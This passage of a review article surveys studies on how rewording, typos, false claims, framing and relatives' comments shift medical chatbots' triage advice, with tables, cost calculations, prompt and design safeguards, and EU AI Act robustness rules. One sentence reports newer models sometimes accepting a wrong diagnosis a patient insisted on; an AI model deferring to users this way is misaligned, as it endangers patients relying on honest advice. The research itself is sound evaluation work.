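The same mistake can occur with questions that resemble one another. Sharma and colleagues generated their support tickets from 15 templates. They estimated how much Jev's errors would cost if software acted on its probabilities instead of its top answer. The extra cost was 1,220 units per 10,000 decisions, with an interval of 940 to 1,500 when they resampled single tickets and 600 to 2,040 when they resampled whole templates. In a similar test on 3,000 phishing emails, the extra cost was significant when they resampled emails but not when they resampled templates, because it all came from one template. A tester who writes 40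 versions of one chest-pain case should resample them together as a single case.

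## What the tests have found

Researchers have tested how models react to style, spelling, framing and the opinions of relatives, mostly with medical questions. The studies use different models, tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly. It is fairer to compare each change in wording with its own control, usually the same question asked again.

### Style, spelling and spacing

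*Sense and Sensitivity* followed a broader test of older models by the same lead researcher. The earlier paper, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, presented in June 2025), tested nine changes to patients' messages. A small language model swapped or removed signs of gender, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. A program added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in lower or upper case.

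The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then labelled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other resource.

The researchers counted how often the advice changed after the rewording and subtracted how often it changed when they resubmitted the original. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. In each cell, the first figure covers all extra changes and the second covers only those towards less care.

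| Change | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 / 6.5 | 5.4 / 3.8 | 6.9 / 1.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 / 3.0 | 1.8 / 2.4 | 1.5 / −0.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 / 5.2 | 1.7 / 4.1 | 2.7 / 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.9 | 0.9 / −0.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 / 3.6 | 0.9 / 4.0 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| Lower case | 6.0 / 5.2 | 1.3 / 3.9 | 2.1 / 1.1 |

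If both figures are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, subtracting the rise in switches towards less care from the rise in all switches gives the rise in switches towards more care. Colourful language changed advice about managing at home the most, but about half of those extra changes went in each direction. Typing errors mostly shifted advice away from managing at home. For visits to a clinician, extra spaces raised switches towards less care by 4.0 points but all switches by only 0.9, so switches towards more care must have become rarer.

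Some of the switches towards less care were mistakes, although overall accuracy did not change. Clinicians had answered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. Judging by their answers, switches to home care for patients who needed more care rose by 4.1 points on average, and by 5.9 points with colourful language.

Here too, subtracting reruns can hide real changes, although the arithmetic differs because the researchers used only the original message's rerun rate. If the probability of a "yes" is *p* for the original message and *q* for the reworded one, the expected remainder is

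$$(q-p)(1-2p)$$

If a rewording lowers the chance of an answer from 90% to 70%, the remainder is 16 points, reasonably close to the true change of 20. But if the model was evenly split on the original wording, the remainder is zero whatever the rewording does. If a rewording makes a likely answer even more likely, the remainder is negative.

Colourful language also comes closer than the other changes to altering the facts. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, a later project from the same group, the instruction for this kind of rewrite was to add exclamations such as "wow" and adverbs such as "really" and "very". A patient who is "very tired" has reported something different from one who is "tired". In the 2025 study, the colourful messages were also 10–15% longer than the originals and scored as less negative in sentiment.

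Changes in advice caused by extra spaces are harder to justify, since the spaces would mean nothing to a doctor. After the program inserted them, Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The women and men in the data had different complaints, which may account for part of the gap, although the researchers had removed conditions specific to one sex. They also deleted the signs of gender and had each model infer the patient's sex. They found similar gaps between the patients the model classified as female and those it classified as male.

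In a further test, the group applied seven of the changes to 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the case as a text and 7.6 points when it took part in a simulated conversation, although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation. Oddly, changes as different as swapping gender and removing capital letters had nearly equal effects, possibly because the models had seen the published exam questions in training and lost some of that advantage with any alteration. The study did not test this explanation.

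Typing errors did less damage in a 2026 experiment by Joshi and colleagues, who corrupted up to half of the characters in a text and never saw a score fall by more than half. In their breakdown by type of error, every drop of more than half came from deleting words. Scores were steadiest on the task most like giving advice, answering questions about medical notes, where performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 47 of 54 comparisons. However, the score for that task measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so a reply with one dangerous wrong word could still do well.

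The instructions given with a case can affect an AI's advice as much as the patient's own words. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) gave three small open models six invented emergencies, each unfolding in three stages, and asked them to assign probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions. The prompt had 21 versions, which differed in features such as politeness, punctuation, urgency and intended audience.

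In all nine combinations of model and general instructions, the probabilities of the actions changed more than those of the diagnoses. By the last stage, the top action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25–58% of comparisons. This matters because patients and clinicians act on the recommendation. But several of the actions, such as giving oxygen and giving fluids, can go together, so a different top action need not mean different care. Harada did not subtract the variation between reruns or check which answers were right.

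### False claims and everyday language

Changing what a message says tends to affect answers more than changing how it sounds. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, compared the two on 300 items: 100 medical exam questions, 100 questions about biomedical research, and 100 tweets to classify as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines.

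One version put a false health claim before the item, with a note that evidence did not support the claim. The other replaced medical terms with everyday ones. The tests used four small models at a temperature of zero.

| Model | Original accuracy | With a false claim | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
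| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and the everyday terms by 1.4. Most of the drop came from the tweets, where accuracy fell by about 12 points, compared with 3.5 on the exam questions. A program had matched the claims to the items by shared vocabulary, so some claims had little to do with the question. In a tweet, a claim such as "natural immunity is always better" may also have made it unclear whose opinion the model was supposed to classify. The test therefore differs from a situation in which a patient repeats a rumour while describing symptoms.

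By Zhao and Yang's own figures, the confidence intervals with and without false claims are separate only for Mistral-7B, although they write that the intervals do not overlap. The effect still has the same direction in all four models. It also fits the pilot by Li and colleagues, in which a stated contrary belief flipped more than twice as many answers as a sentence about worry.

Everyday language sometimes led models to wrong answers. In one exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the rewrite replaced the names of two laboratory measures, and two of the four models switched to a wrong answer. The substitution made it harder to connect the question with its answer options.

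### Asking whether a treatment works or fails

People who doubt a treatment may ask about it differently from people who hope it will work. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether such differences in wording change what models report about the same evidence. For each of 368 systematic reviews, they gave the models the abstracts of the clinical trials and asked paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" A search engine returns different documents for different wordings, and supplying the abstracts removed this common reason for different answers.

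Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply presented the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

When a model received the same positively worded question twice, its two replies pointed the same way in 76.2% of cases. When it received one positive and one negative version, they did so in 72.0%. Opposite framing therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the 24% that repetition alone produced. Agreement dropped in all eight models, and the drop was largest when the questions asked how effective or how ineffective a treatment was.

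The effect was larger in conversations. Over four turns, the simulated patient cited a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked for confirmation, and finally thanked the model for its recommendation. Agreement was 78.4% when two conversations had the same framing and 70.7% when they had opposite framings. The gap generally grew from turn to turn, though not for GPT-5.1 or one of the medical models. Because the model may never have given the recommendation it is thanked for, the last turn also tests whether it corrects a false account of the conversation.

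Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions. Models may answer the negative version, "How ineffective is X for Y?", less consistently because its wording is awkward. If so, part of the 4 points would reflect this inconsistency rather than a steady shift towards pessimism. Repeating the negative questions too would show whether models answer them less consistently.

Plain language did not make the framing effect worse, although the researchers had expected it to. Agreement fell from 76.1% to 71.5% with technical terms and from 75.5% to 71.9% with plain ones. Some of the plain versions were much vaguer. One turned a question about radiotherapy and chemotherapy for a particular cancer of the womb into "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The models were still given the right trial abstracts, so the vagueness may have mattered less than it would for a patient using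 an ordinary chatbot.

### Relatives who play down the symptoms

Patients often report what other people think, for example that a friend said their symptoms were nothing serious. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested such remarks on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios for their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results.

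The study tested every combination of four factors, each with two settings: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases and 960 replies, all collected between 9 and 11 January 2026. The service, which ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians had set the right level in advance, and for half of the cases they accepted two adjacent levels.

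In those borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) without a comment and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, a fourfold increase. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and it does not mean that shifts became 12 times as common. In cases with a single right answer, comments had no significant effect, which fits other evidence that wording matters most when the choice is close.

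Only 21 of the 40 shifts went towards less urgent care, which is weaker evidence than the abstract suggests when it says that most shifts went that way when family or friends minimised symptoms. The 40 also include the eight shifts that occurred without any comment. Some of the comments were false alarms instead of reassurance, and the main results do not separate the two. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The experiment is good evidence that other people's opinions move borderline advice, but it does not establish how much danger a reassuring relative adds.

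Neither race nor sex had a significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The difference in under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient needed) between Black and white patients could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +14 points.

The starkest result came from a case describing a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. When the case included only symptoms, the service displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants. After the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none of them. Random variation cannot explain this difference. The banner is a feature of the platform, so the fault may lie in software separate from the model that writes the replies, but either way the patient does not see the crisis line.

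### OpenAI's objection and a replication

The study became known for finding that, in cases physicians considered clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 replies (51.6%). The replies came from four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged replies. In a separate check with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health missed none.

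OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and the company told Medical Economics that the chatbot is built for conversations of several turns. The prompt did rule out clarifying questions and require one of four letters as the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply in their paper that real users give less complete information than the test cases, so the chatbot is unlikely to perform better in practice. That is plausible for a first message but less certain for a whole conversation, in which the chatbot can ask for missing information.

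In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested part of the objection by running the 60 published cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's style, and either required the model to answer with a letter or let it answer freely. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and found that eight of the 60 had changed the urgency or content, so the team replaced those eight.

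| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Advice within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Writing the messages in the patient's style raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by about 2 points when they wrote freely. In the emergencies, the form of the answer made a much larger difference. Given identical patient-style messages, the models under-triaged 21% of the time when they answered with a letter and 50% when they wrote freely.

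Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was classified as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, but many advised more urgent care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two model judges had to reduce this plan to a single letter representing a triage category. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

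OpenAI is therefore right that the format affects the result, but the models failed more often when they could write freely. The replication also gave the patient no chance to reply, although 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. It tested models through a programming interface rather than ChatGPT Health itself. ChatGPT Health had missed one in four emergencies on the original prompts that contained no comments or obstacles, which is a fairer comparison for the 16.7% than the published 51.6%.

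The main replication left out the relatives' comments, but a smaller test by the same team included them. It used all 16 variants of each of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its advice varied most when someone had commented on the symptoms. The effect of a relative's opinion therefore appears to depend on the model.

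### How people respond to the same changes

Human readers also react to wording, so a model's inconsistency is easier to interpret when it can be compared with theirs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* provides that comparison for 800 texts based on 200 cases. Of these texts, 500 are cancer messages and Reddit posts, either unchanged or with altered gender or style. The other 300 present 100 exam and dermatology cases in three forms: the original, a conversation between two AI agents, and a summary of that conversation.

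GPT-4, two Llama models and Palmyra-Med answered three questions about every text: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should have a test or other resource. Each model answered each question three times, for a total of 28,800 answers. Three of 36 American medical students also answered the questions about each text, for a total of 7,200 answers. The students worked in April and May 2025, and none saw two versions of the same case.

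The students often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect, and it was even lower for the summaries. They recommended managing at home more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points. The students are a comparison group, not a reference standard, and experienced doctors might have answered differently.

The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style affect models more than people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one:

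$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the "yes" or "no" answers to the original and altered texts, and a higher value is supposed to mean steadier decisions. But the value also depends on how evenly the answers are split between "yes" and "no". If a student answers "yes" to half of the cases and changes one answer in five after the rewording, the mutual information is 0.28. If a model answers "yes" to 2% of the cases and never changes an answer, the mutual information is only 0.14.

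This is a serious problem here because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. Their low scores may reflect those lopsided answers as much as any reaction to style. The students' advantage is still notable because different students read the two versions, and disagreements between them should have lowered their score. A better test would count changed answers, with reruns as a control for the models and second readers as a control for the students.

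The machine-written texts had the opposite effect. When students read a summary instead of the original case, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. Random disagreement would not push the students' answers in one direction, so their shift is probably real.

The cause is less clear. The simulated patient answered only the questions the simulated doctor asked, one sentence at a time, so any fact the doctor didn't ask about would be missing from the conversation and the summary. Students who ordered fewer tests may have been responding sensibly to a case with fewer worrying findings. If so, the models' consistency is not a strength, because they gave the same advice with part of the evidence missing.

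### Outside medicine

There is much less controlled evidence on ordinary wording in law, public benefits, finance, hiring and education. The support tickets in *Typedbench* are the nearest business example, but Sharma and colleagues reworded the company's rule and left the customers' tickets unchanged. The large swings in accuracy should concern anyone who writes instructions for such a system, but they provide little evidence about whether an angry customer and a polite one would get the same priority.

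The study of Colombian law discussed earlier has a similar limit. It measured which models chose the right option in fixed questions, but people with legal disputes do not write in that form. A high score does not show whether a model would give the same deadline to two tenants who describe the same eviction differently.

The medical percentages are a poor substitute for tests in these fields. A litigant who leaves out the jurisdiction may have omitted the fact that decides the case, while a patient's diagnosis can stay the same without her postcode. Triage also has a few ordered levels of urgency that physicians can agree on in advance, at least roughly. Advice on whether to accept a settlement has no such scale, so a tester would have to build a reference standard before counting how often the advice got worse.

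### Agreement and conflict between the studies

The clearest finding across the studies is that changing the information in a prompt does more damage than changing its style. Deleted words did more harm than misspelled ones, and false claims did more harm than lay vocabulary. The studies also found that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether advice stays consistent when the wording changes. Gourabathina and colleagues found that mistaken advice to stay at home increased while accuracy stayed the same, and Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pilot.

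That second point resolves an apparent conflict over typing errors. Joshi and colleagues describe models as quite robust to typing errors, while Gourabathina and colleagues report that such errors changed advice about managing at home by 7 points. Joshi and colleagues compared average scores before and after the errors were added, while Gourabathina and colleagues counted the individual decisions that changed. Both can be right if some patients got better advice and others got worse advice.

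The findings on everyday language are harder to reconcile. Both Yun and colleagues and Zhao and Yang found that it made little difference to which conclusion or option a model chose. *MIRA* examined open replies and found that they left out more important information when questions were less technical and less structured. Plain wording may therefore have more effect on how much a model tells a patient than on which answer it chooses. Differences in the facts supplied could also explain the discrepancy, and no study has separated the two explanations.

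The two studies from the Massachusetts group also got different results, although they drew on the same cancer messages and Reddit posts and used similar models. In the earlier study, the models answered the patient and another model classified the reply. Rewording led them to recommend managing at home to more patients who needed care. *The MedPerturb Dataset* asked for a bare "yes" or "no", and the models hardly ever recommended managing at home, whatever the wording. As in the triage replication, the form of the answer seems to have determined how much the wording could matter.

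### Whether newer models do better

Many of these results come from GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models are often steadier, but not always. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed meaningless text before exam questions, GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 was not. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave consistent answers less often when Yun and colleagues reversed the framing. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes accepted a wrong diagnosis that a patient insisted on.

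Tests of accuracy have had more favourable results. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians judged each reply against standards fixed in advance, without knowing which model had written it.

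| Model | Clinically acceptable replies | Emergencies under-triaged | Consistent when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 22% | 84.7% |

ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 emergencies (8%). That rate is not comparable with the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health in January, because the questions differed and the January figure rests on two conditions. Within this study, the gap between 8% and 22% suggests that the choice of chatbot can matter more to a patient than most of the wording changes described above.

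Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice with the same wording, in separate conversations about ten days apart. They used the public websites, so an unannounced update between the two rounds could have caused some of the differences. Even so, their last column gives a rough baseline for how often these models' answers change when the same question is repeated. The clinical content of the reply changed for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and for about 15% with Grok 4.1.

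## Turning results into advice, design and rules

Measuring how wording changes a chatbot's advice can lead to tips for users, changes to the chatbot or legal requirements. All three depend on a judgement about which mistakes matter most, and people in different circumstances will judge differently.

### Choosing a balance of risks

When GPT-5-mini answered neutral rewrites of patients' messages instead of the originals, its lists of diagnoses were shorter and more plausible but left out dangerous conditions more often. Li and colleagues call each such balance between plausibility and coverage an operating point, and they think the right one depends on the user, the task and the setting. Tamponi and colleagues describe the same kind of choice in other systems. A video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, and the owner of a shoplifting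 detector may accept false alerts to catch most thieves.

Li and colleagues suggest weighting the different errors according to what clinicians or users care about, but they do not publish any weights. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{expected cost} = \pi M(1-s) + Fu$$

Here π is the chance that the user has a dangerous condition, *s* is the chance that the reply mentions it, and *M* is the harm from missing it. The reply also contains *u* implausible diagnoses, each causing harm *F* through worry or wasted appointments.

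Suppose two people consult GPT-5-mini, and each has a 2% chance of a dangerous condition. One lives alone, and nobody would notice if he collapsed, so he considers a missed emergency 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The other loses a day's pay whenever she has a false alarm checked, so she considers a missed emergency only 100 times as bad. The 2% and both ratios are invented, but the first two rows of the table come from the published scores.

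| | Patient's own message | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conditions mentioned | 44.3% | 25.3% |
| Implausible diagnoses per reply | 1.64 | 0.41 |
| Expected cost to him | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| Expected cost to her | 2.8 | 1.9 |

He is better off with the longer list and she with the shorter one. The break-even ratio is about 320. This ratio also depends on the symptom. If her chance of a dangerous condition were 10%, as it might be with chest pain, the ratio would fall to about 64, and she too would do better with the longer list.

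The result depends on what counts as a false alarm. A plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong can also keep someone awake at night. If every diagnosis on the list counted, the break-even ratio at 2% would rise to about 1,070, and even the man who lives alone would narrowly prefer the shorter list. The formula also assumes that people act on any warning in the reply, but participants in the Oxford-led experiment often failed to do so.

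Guidance based on such results therefore has to name the model, the date and the kind of question, and state what gets worse as well as what improves. Telling people to "write neutrally for a more accurate answer" would mislead the man who lives alone. It would also go beyond the evidence, because the rewrites changed the patient's question as well as the style.

### Advice on what to write

The best-supported advice is to include the facts a clinician would ask for, since GPT-4.1-mini answered fewer exam questions correctly without the symptom history or the test results. But those tests did not measure whether advising people to include these facts gets them to do it. Participants in the Oxford-led experiment left facts out even with a full written scenario in front of them, so "give as much detail as possible" would probably achieve little. A short list of specific questions is more promising: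 when the problem began, how suddenly, whether it is getting worse, what brings it on or relieves it, and the person's age, long-term illnesses and medicines. Answering them takes time, so someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance instead.

It may also help users to describe their symptoms before suggesting a cause, because models can give a user's guess too much weight. The user then sees at least one answer that the guess did not influence. A doctor's diagnosis, however, is evidence and belongs in the first message.

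The results do not support telling people to hide their fear, which may carry information about how ill they are.

### Instructions added to the prompt

A user or a company can tell the model to ignore irrelevant details instead of asking patients to leave them out. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) called this an "inoculation" and tested it on six models in November and December 2025.

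They wrote two cases. In one, a patient had collapsed and shaken three times but had normal brain scans and recordings, and the correct diagnosis was epilepsy. In the other, a patient with epilepsy had a seizure despite taking medicine, and the correct advice was to adjust the treatment. Each case had a version with a well-off man, such as a banker from Texas, and a version with a poor woman, such as an undocumented migrant from Mexico in dirty clothes. The added instruction was to consider the answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed". Each model answered every version ten times. The cells show the percentage of correct answers for the man, then for the woman.

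| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
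| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Average | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

The average gap between the man and the woman fell from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Gemini 3 Pro accounted for much of that drop. Without it, the gap would have fallen only from 40 to 32 points for diagnosis and from 16 to 12 for treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse at diagnosing the woman, and its treatment gap narrowed partly because its advice to the man got worse. Claude Opus 4.5 began with no diagnostic gap because it was wrong every time, so a small gap doesn't indicate good advice unless accuracy is high.

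Sex and social status changed together, so their effects on the models' answers can't be separated. Sex may also have been legitimate evidence, since non-epileptic seizures are more common in women. The study also lacked a control instruction that only told the models to think again, and that instruction alone might have raised accuracy.

The model also has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and it could get this wrong. The woman's origin could be medically relevant even if it looks like a social detail, because a parasitic brain infection is a common cause of seizures in parts of Latin America. Her normal scan made that infection unlikely, but a model that ignored origin could miss it in another patient. Bhansali and colleagues did not test a case in which a seemingly irrelevant detail mattered.

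An instruction can also ask for more caution. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini in the system prompt (the company's part of the prompt) to consider dangerous conditions, its lists more than doubled in length. Coverage also rose, but the paper does not report by how much, so it is hard to judge whether the gain justifies the longer lists.

Under the cost formula, if each of the 4.66 extra diagnoses counted as a false alarm, coverage would have to rise by at least 23 points, from 26.6% to about 50%, to justify the longer list for the man who lives alone. For the woman who loses a day's pay, no improvement in coverage could justify it at a 2% risk. Users of ordinary chatbots usually can't edit the system prompt, and the group did not test the same request in a user's own message.

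The effect of telling the model to play a role is less predictable. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models a one-sentence role, such as an emergency physician or nurse. The models chose between self-care, routine care and emergency care for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and for 201 routine cases. The emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 points, but often lowered it on the routine ones by about 10 points. A role that simply made every answer more urgent would produce the same pattern.

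Asking a model to act as a "cautious" physician did not reliably make its advice more cautious. The largest model recommended emergency care in 72% of cases with the "cautious" prompt and 69% with the "bold" one, but two other models recommended it more often with the "bold" prompt. A hospital that adds the word "cautious" to its prompt therefore has to check how the word affects advice in its own system, separately for urgent and routine patients.

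### Rewriting, asking and comparing

A company could also rewrite every message automatically, so that patients don't have to learn how to write for a machine. Rewriting takes an extra model call and can lose a fact. In the neutralization experiment, the replies to rewritten messages also mentioned fewer dangerous conditions and expressed less uncertainty. Patients would not normally see the version the model answered, so they could not notice that a detail such as "the tightness came on suddenly" was missing. A service could show them the rewritten message and let them correct it, but a frightened person may approve it without reading closely.

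Asking a question can help when a message lacks information that rewriting cannot supply. The system described earlier that collected background before answering gave safer replies after an average of only two or three questions. Li and colleagues recommend clarifying questions but did not test them. They warn that benchmarks reward definite answers, which can make a model more likely to settle on a diagnosis before it has the facts.

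A question is worth asking if a possible answer would change the advice. When a patient has a severe headache, asking whether it reached its worst within a minute is usually more useful than asking about their job, because the answer can distinguish an emergency from a headache that needs only a painkiller and rest. Each question also delays the advice and gives the patient another chance to give up, so a reply to possible heart symptoms should give the emergency warning before asking questions. Counting questions could also hide a failure, because a chatbot that asks six polite questions looks thorough even if it never asks a vomiting patient about diabetes.

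Another safeguard is to submit several versions of a message and pass the case to a nurse or doctor if the recommended actions differ. Suppose a model gives the right advice 80% of the time and its errors on three wordings are independent. All three answers will be right in 51.2% of cases and wrong in 0.8%, and the remaining 48% will go to a nurse or doctor. Among the cases the system answers itself, the error rate falls from 20% to about 1.5%.

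Real errors are unlikely to be independent across wordings. Suppose instead that the model is always wrong on 15% of questions and right about 94% of the time on the others, which also gives 80% accuracy overall. Now only 14% of cases go to a person, but 17.5% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Comparing wordings catches only errors that vary with the wording, and people may take three matching wrong answers as confirmation.

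The method triples the computing cost and requires someone to handle the difficult cases, including at night. Patients can rephrase a question themselves for free, but they have to decide what to do with conflicting answers. Rephrasing until an answer is reassuring would defeat the purpose. Following the most urgent answer is safer but leads to more false alarms. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of causing a false alarm, three wordings have a 27% chance of causing at least one.

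### Training models to be consistent

Developers can try to remove the sensitivity itself. In consistency training, the model sees two versions of a question and pays a penalty when its answers differ. In a common form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The first term measures how far the answer to the original question *x* is from the right answer *y*. In the second term, *D* is the distance between the model's probabilities for *x* and for the reworded question *x*′, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving everyone the same reply.

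The 2026 paper with the example about fluid around the lungs reports that a similar method, which trains a small set of added weights, made a medical image model more consistent across paraphrases. That is encouraging for yes/no questions about scans but weak evidence about long replies to patients.

Training a model on pairs of equivalent wordings would help even users who never read any guidance. However, only people with access to the model's weights can do this, and the result depends on which wordings they pair. If the developer treats "chest pain" and "a bit of chest pain" as equivalent, the model learns to ignore a difference that may matter. Removing the weights behind sycophancy in open models had a similar side effect. Directional tests, in which the facts change, can reveal this problem.

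### Who should carry the burden

One objection to user guidance is that it shifts responsibility from the company that built the chatbot to the person who is ill. The people most likely to leave out a fact or write in a panic are also the least likely to have read the guidance. Carefully written guidance helps confident readers most, so it could widen the gap between them and other users. A company could also excuse a chatbot's bad advice by pointing out that the patient hadn't followed an instruction to mention when the pain began.

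Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that people already use these products and need help with them as they are. A tip that prompts a patient to mention that her symptoms began suddenly could save her life now, before newer models are available.

Both points are sound, but they lead to different priorities. The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to remove risks through design first, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. By that standard, telling users to "say how suddenly the pain came on" is a temporary substitute for a chatbot that asks. The same experiment can inform both the guidance and the design, because if leaving out a fact changes the advice, the software should ask for it. Testers could also measure how much harm remains despite the guidance by including people who have not read it and reporting results separately for those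 with low literacy.

### The EU's robustness requirement

European law puts part of this burden on developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A separate paragraph covers attackers. The quoted wording fits benign variation well, since a patient who describes a symptom in an unusual way is interacting with the system normally.

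Article 15 also requires developers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Accuracy alone would not reveal that a change in wording helps some patients and harms as many others. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, also requires information on robustness and on foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. This is close to the manual that Li and colleagues want, but it is for the organisations that deploy the system, such as hospitals, rather than their patients.

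Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting aims without measures or thresholds. The Act leaves those details to technical standards, but the only robustness standard the EU had adopted by late 2025 was a general overview for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough. They propose a list of relevant changes for each field and a public collection of tested methods that developers can add to.

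A usable requirement for a triage chatbot would have to be much more specific. It might limit how often rewording the description of a possible heart attack makes the advice less urgent, after accounting for variation between identical runs. It might also specify which rewordings to test and how many runs to do. Choosing the limit would again mean weighing missed emergencies against false alarms.

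### A later start for high-risk systems

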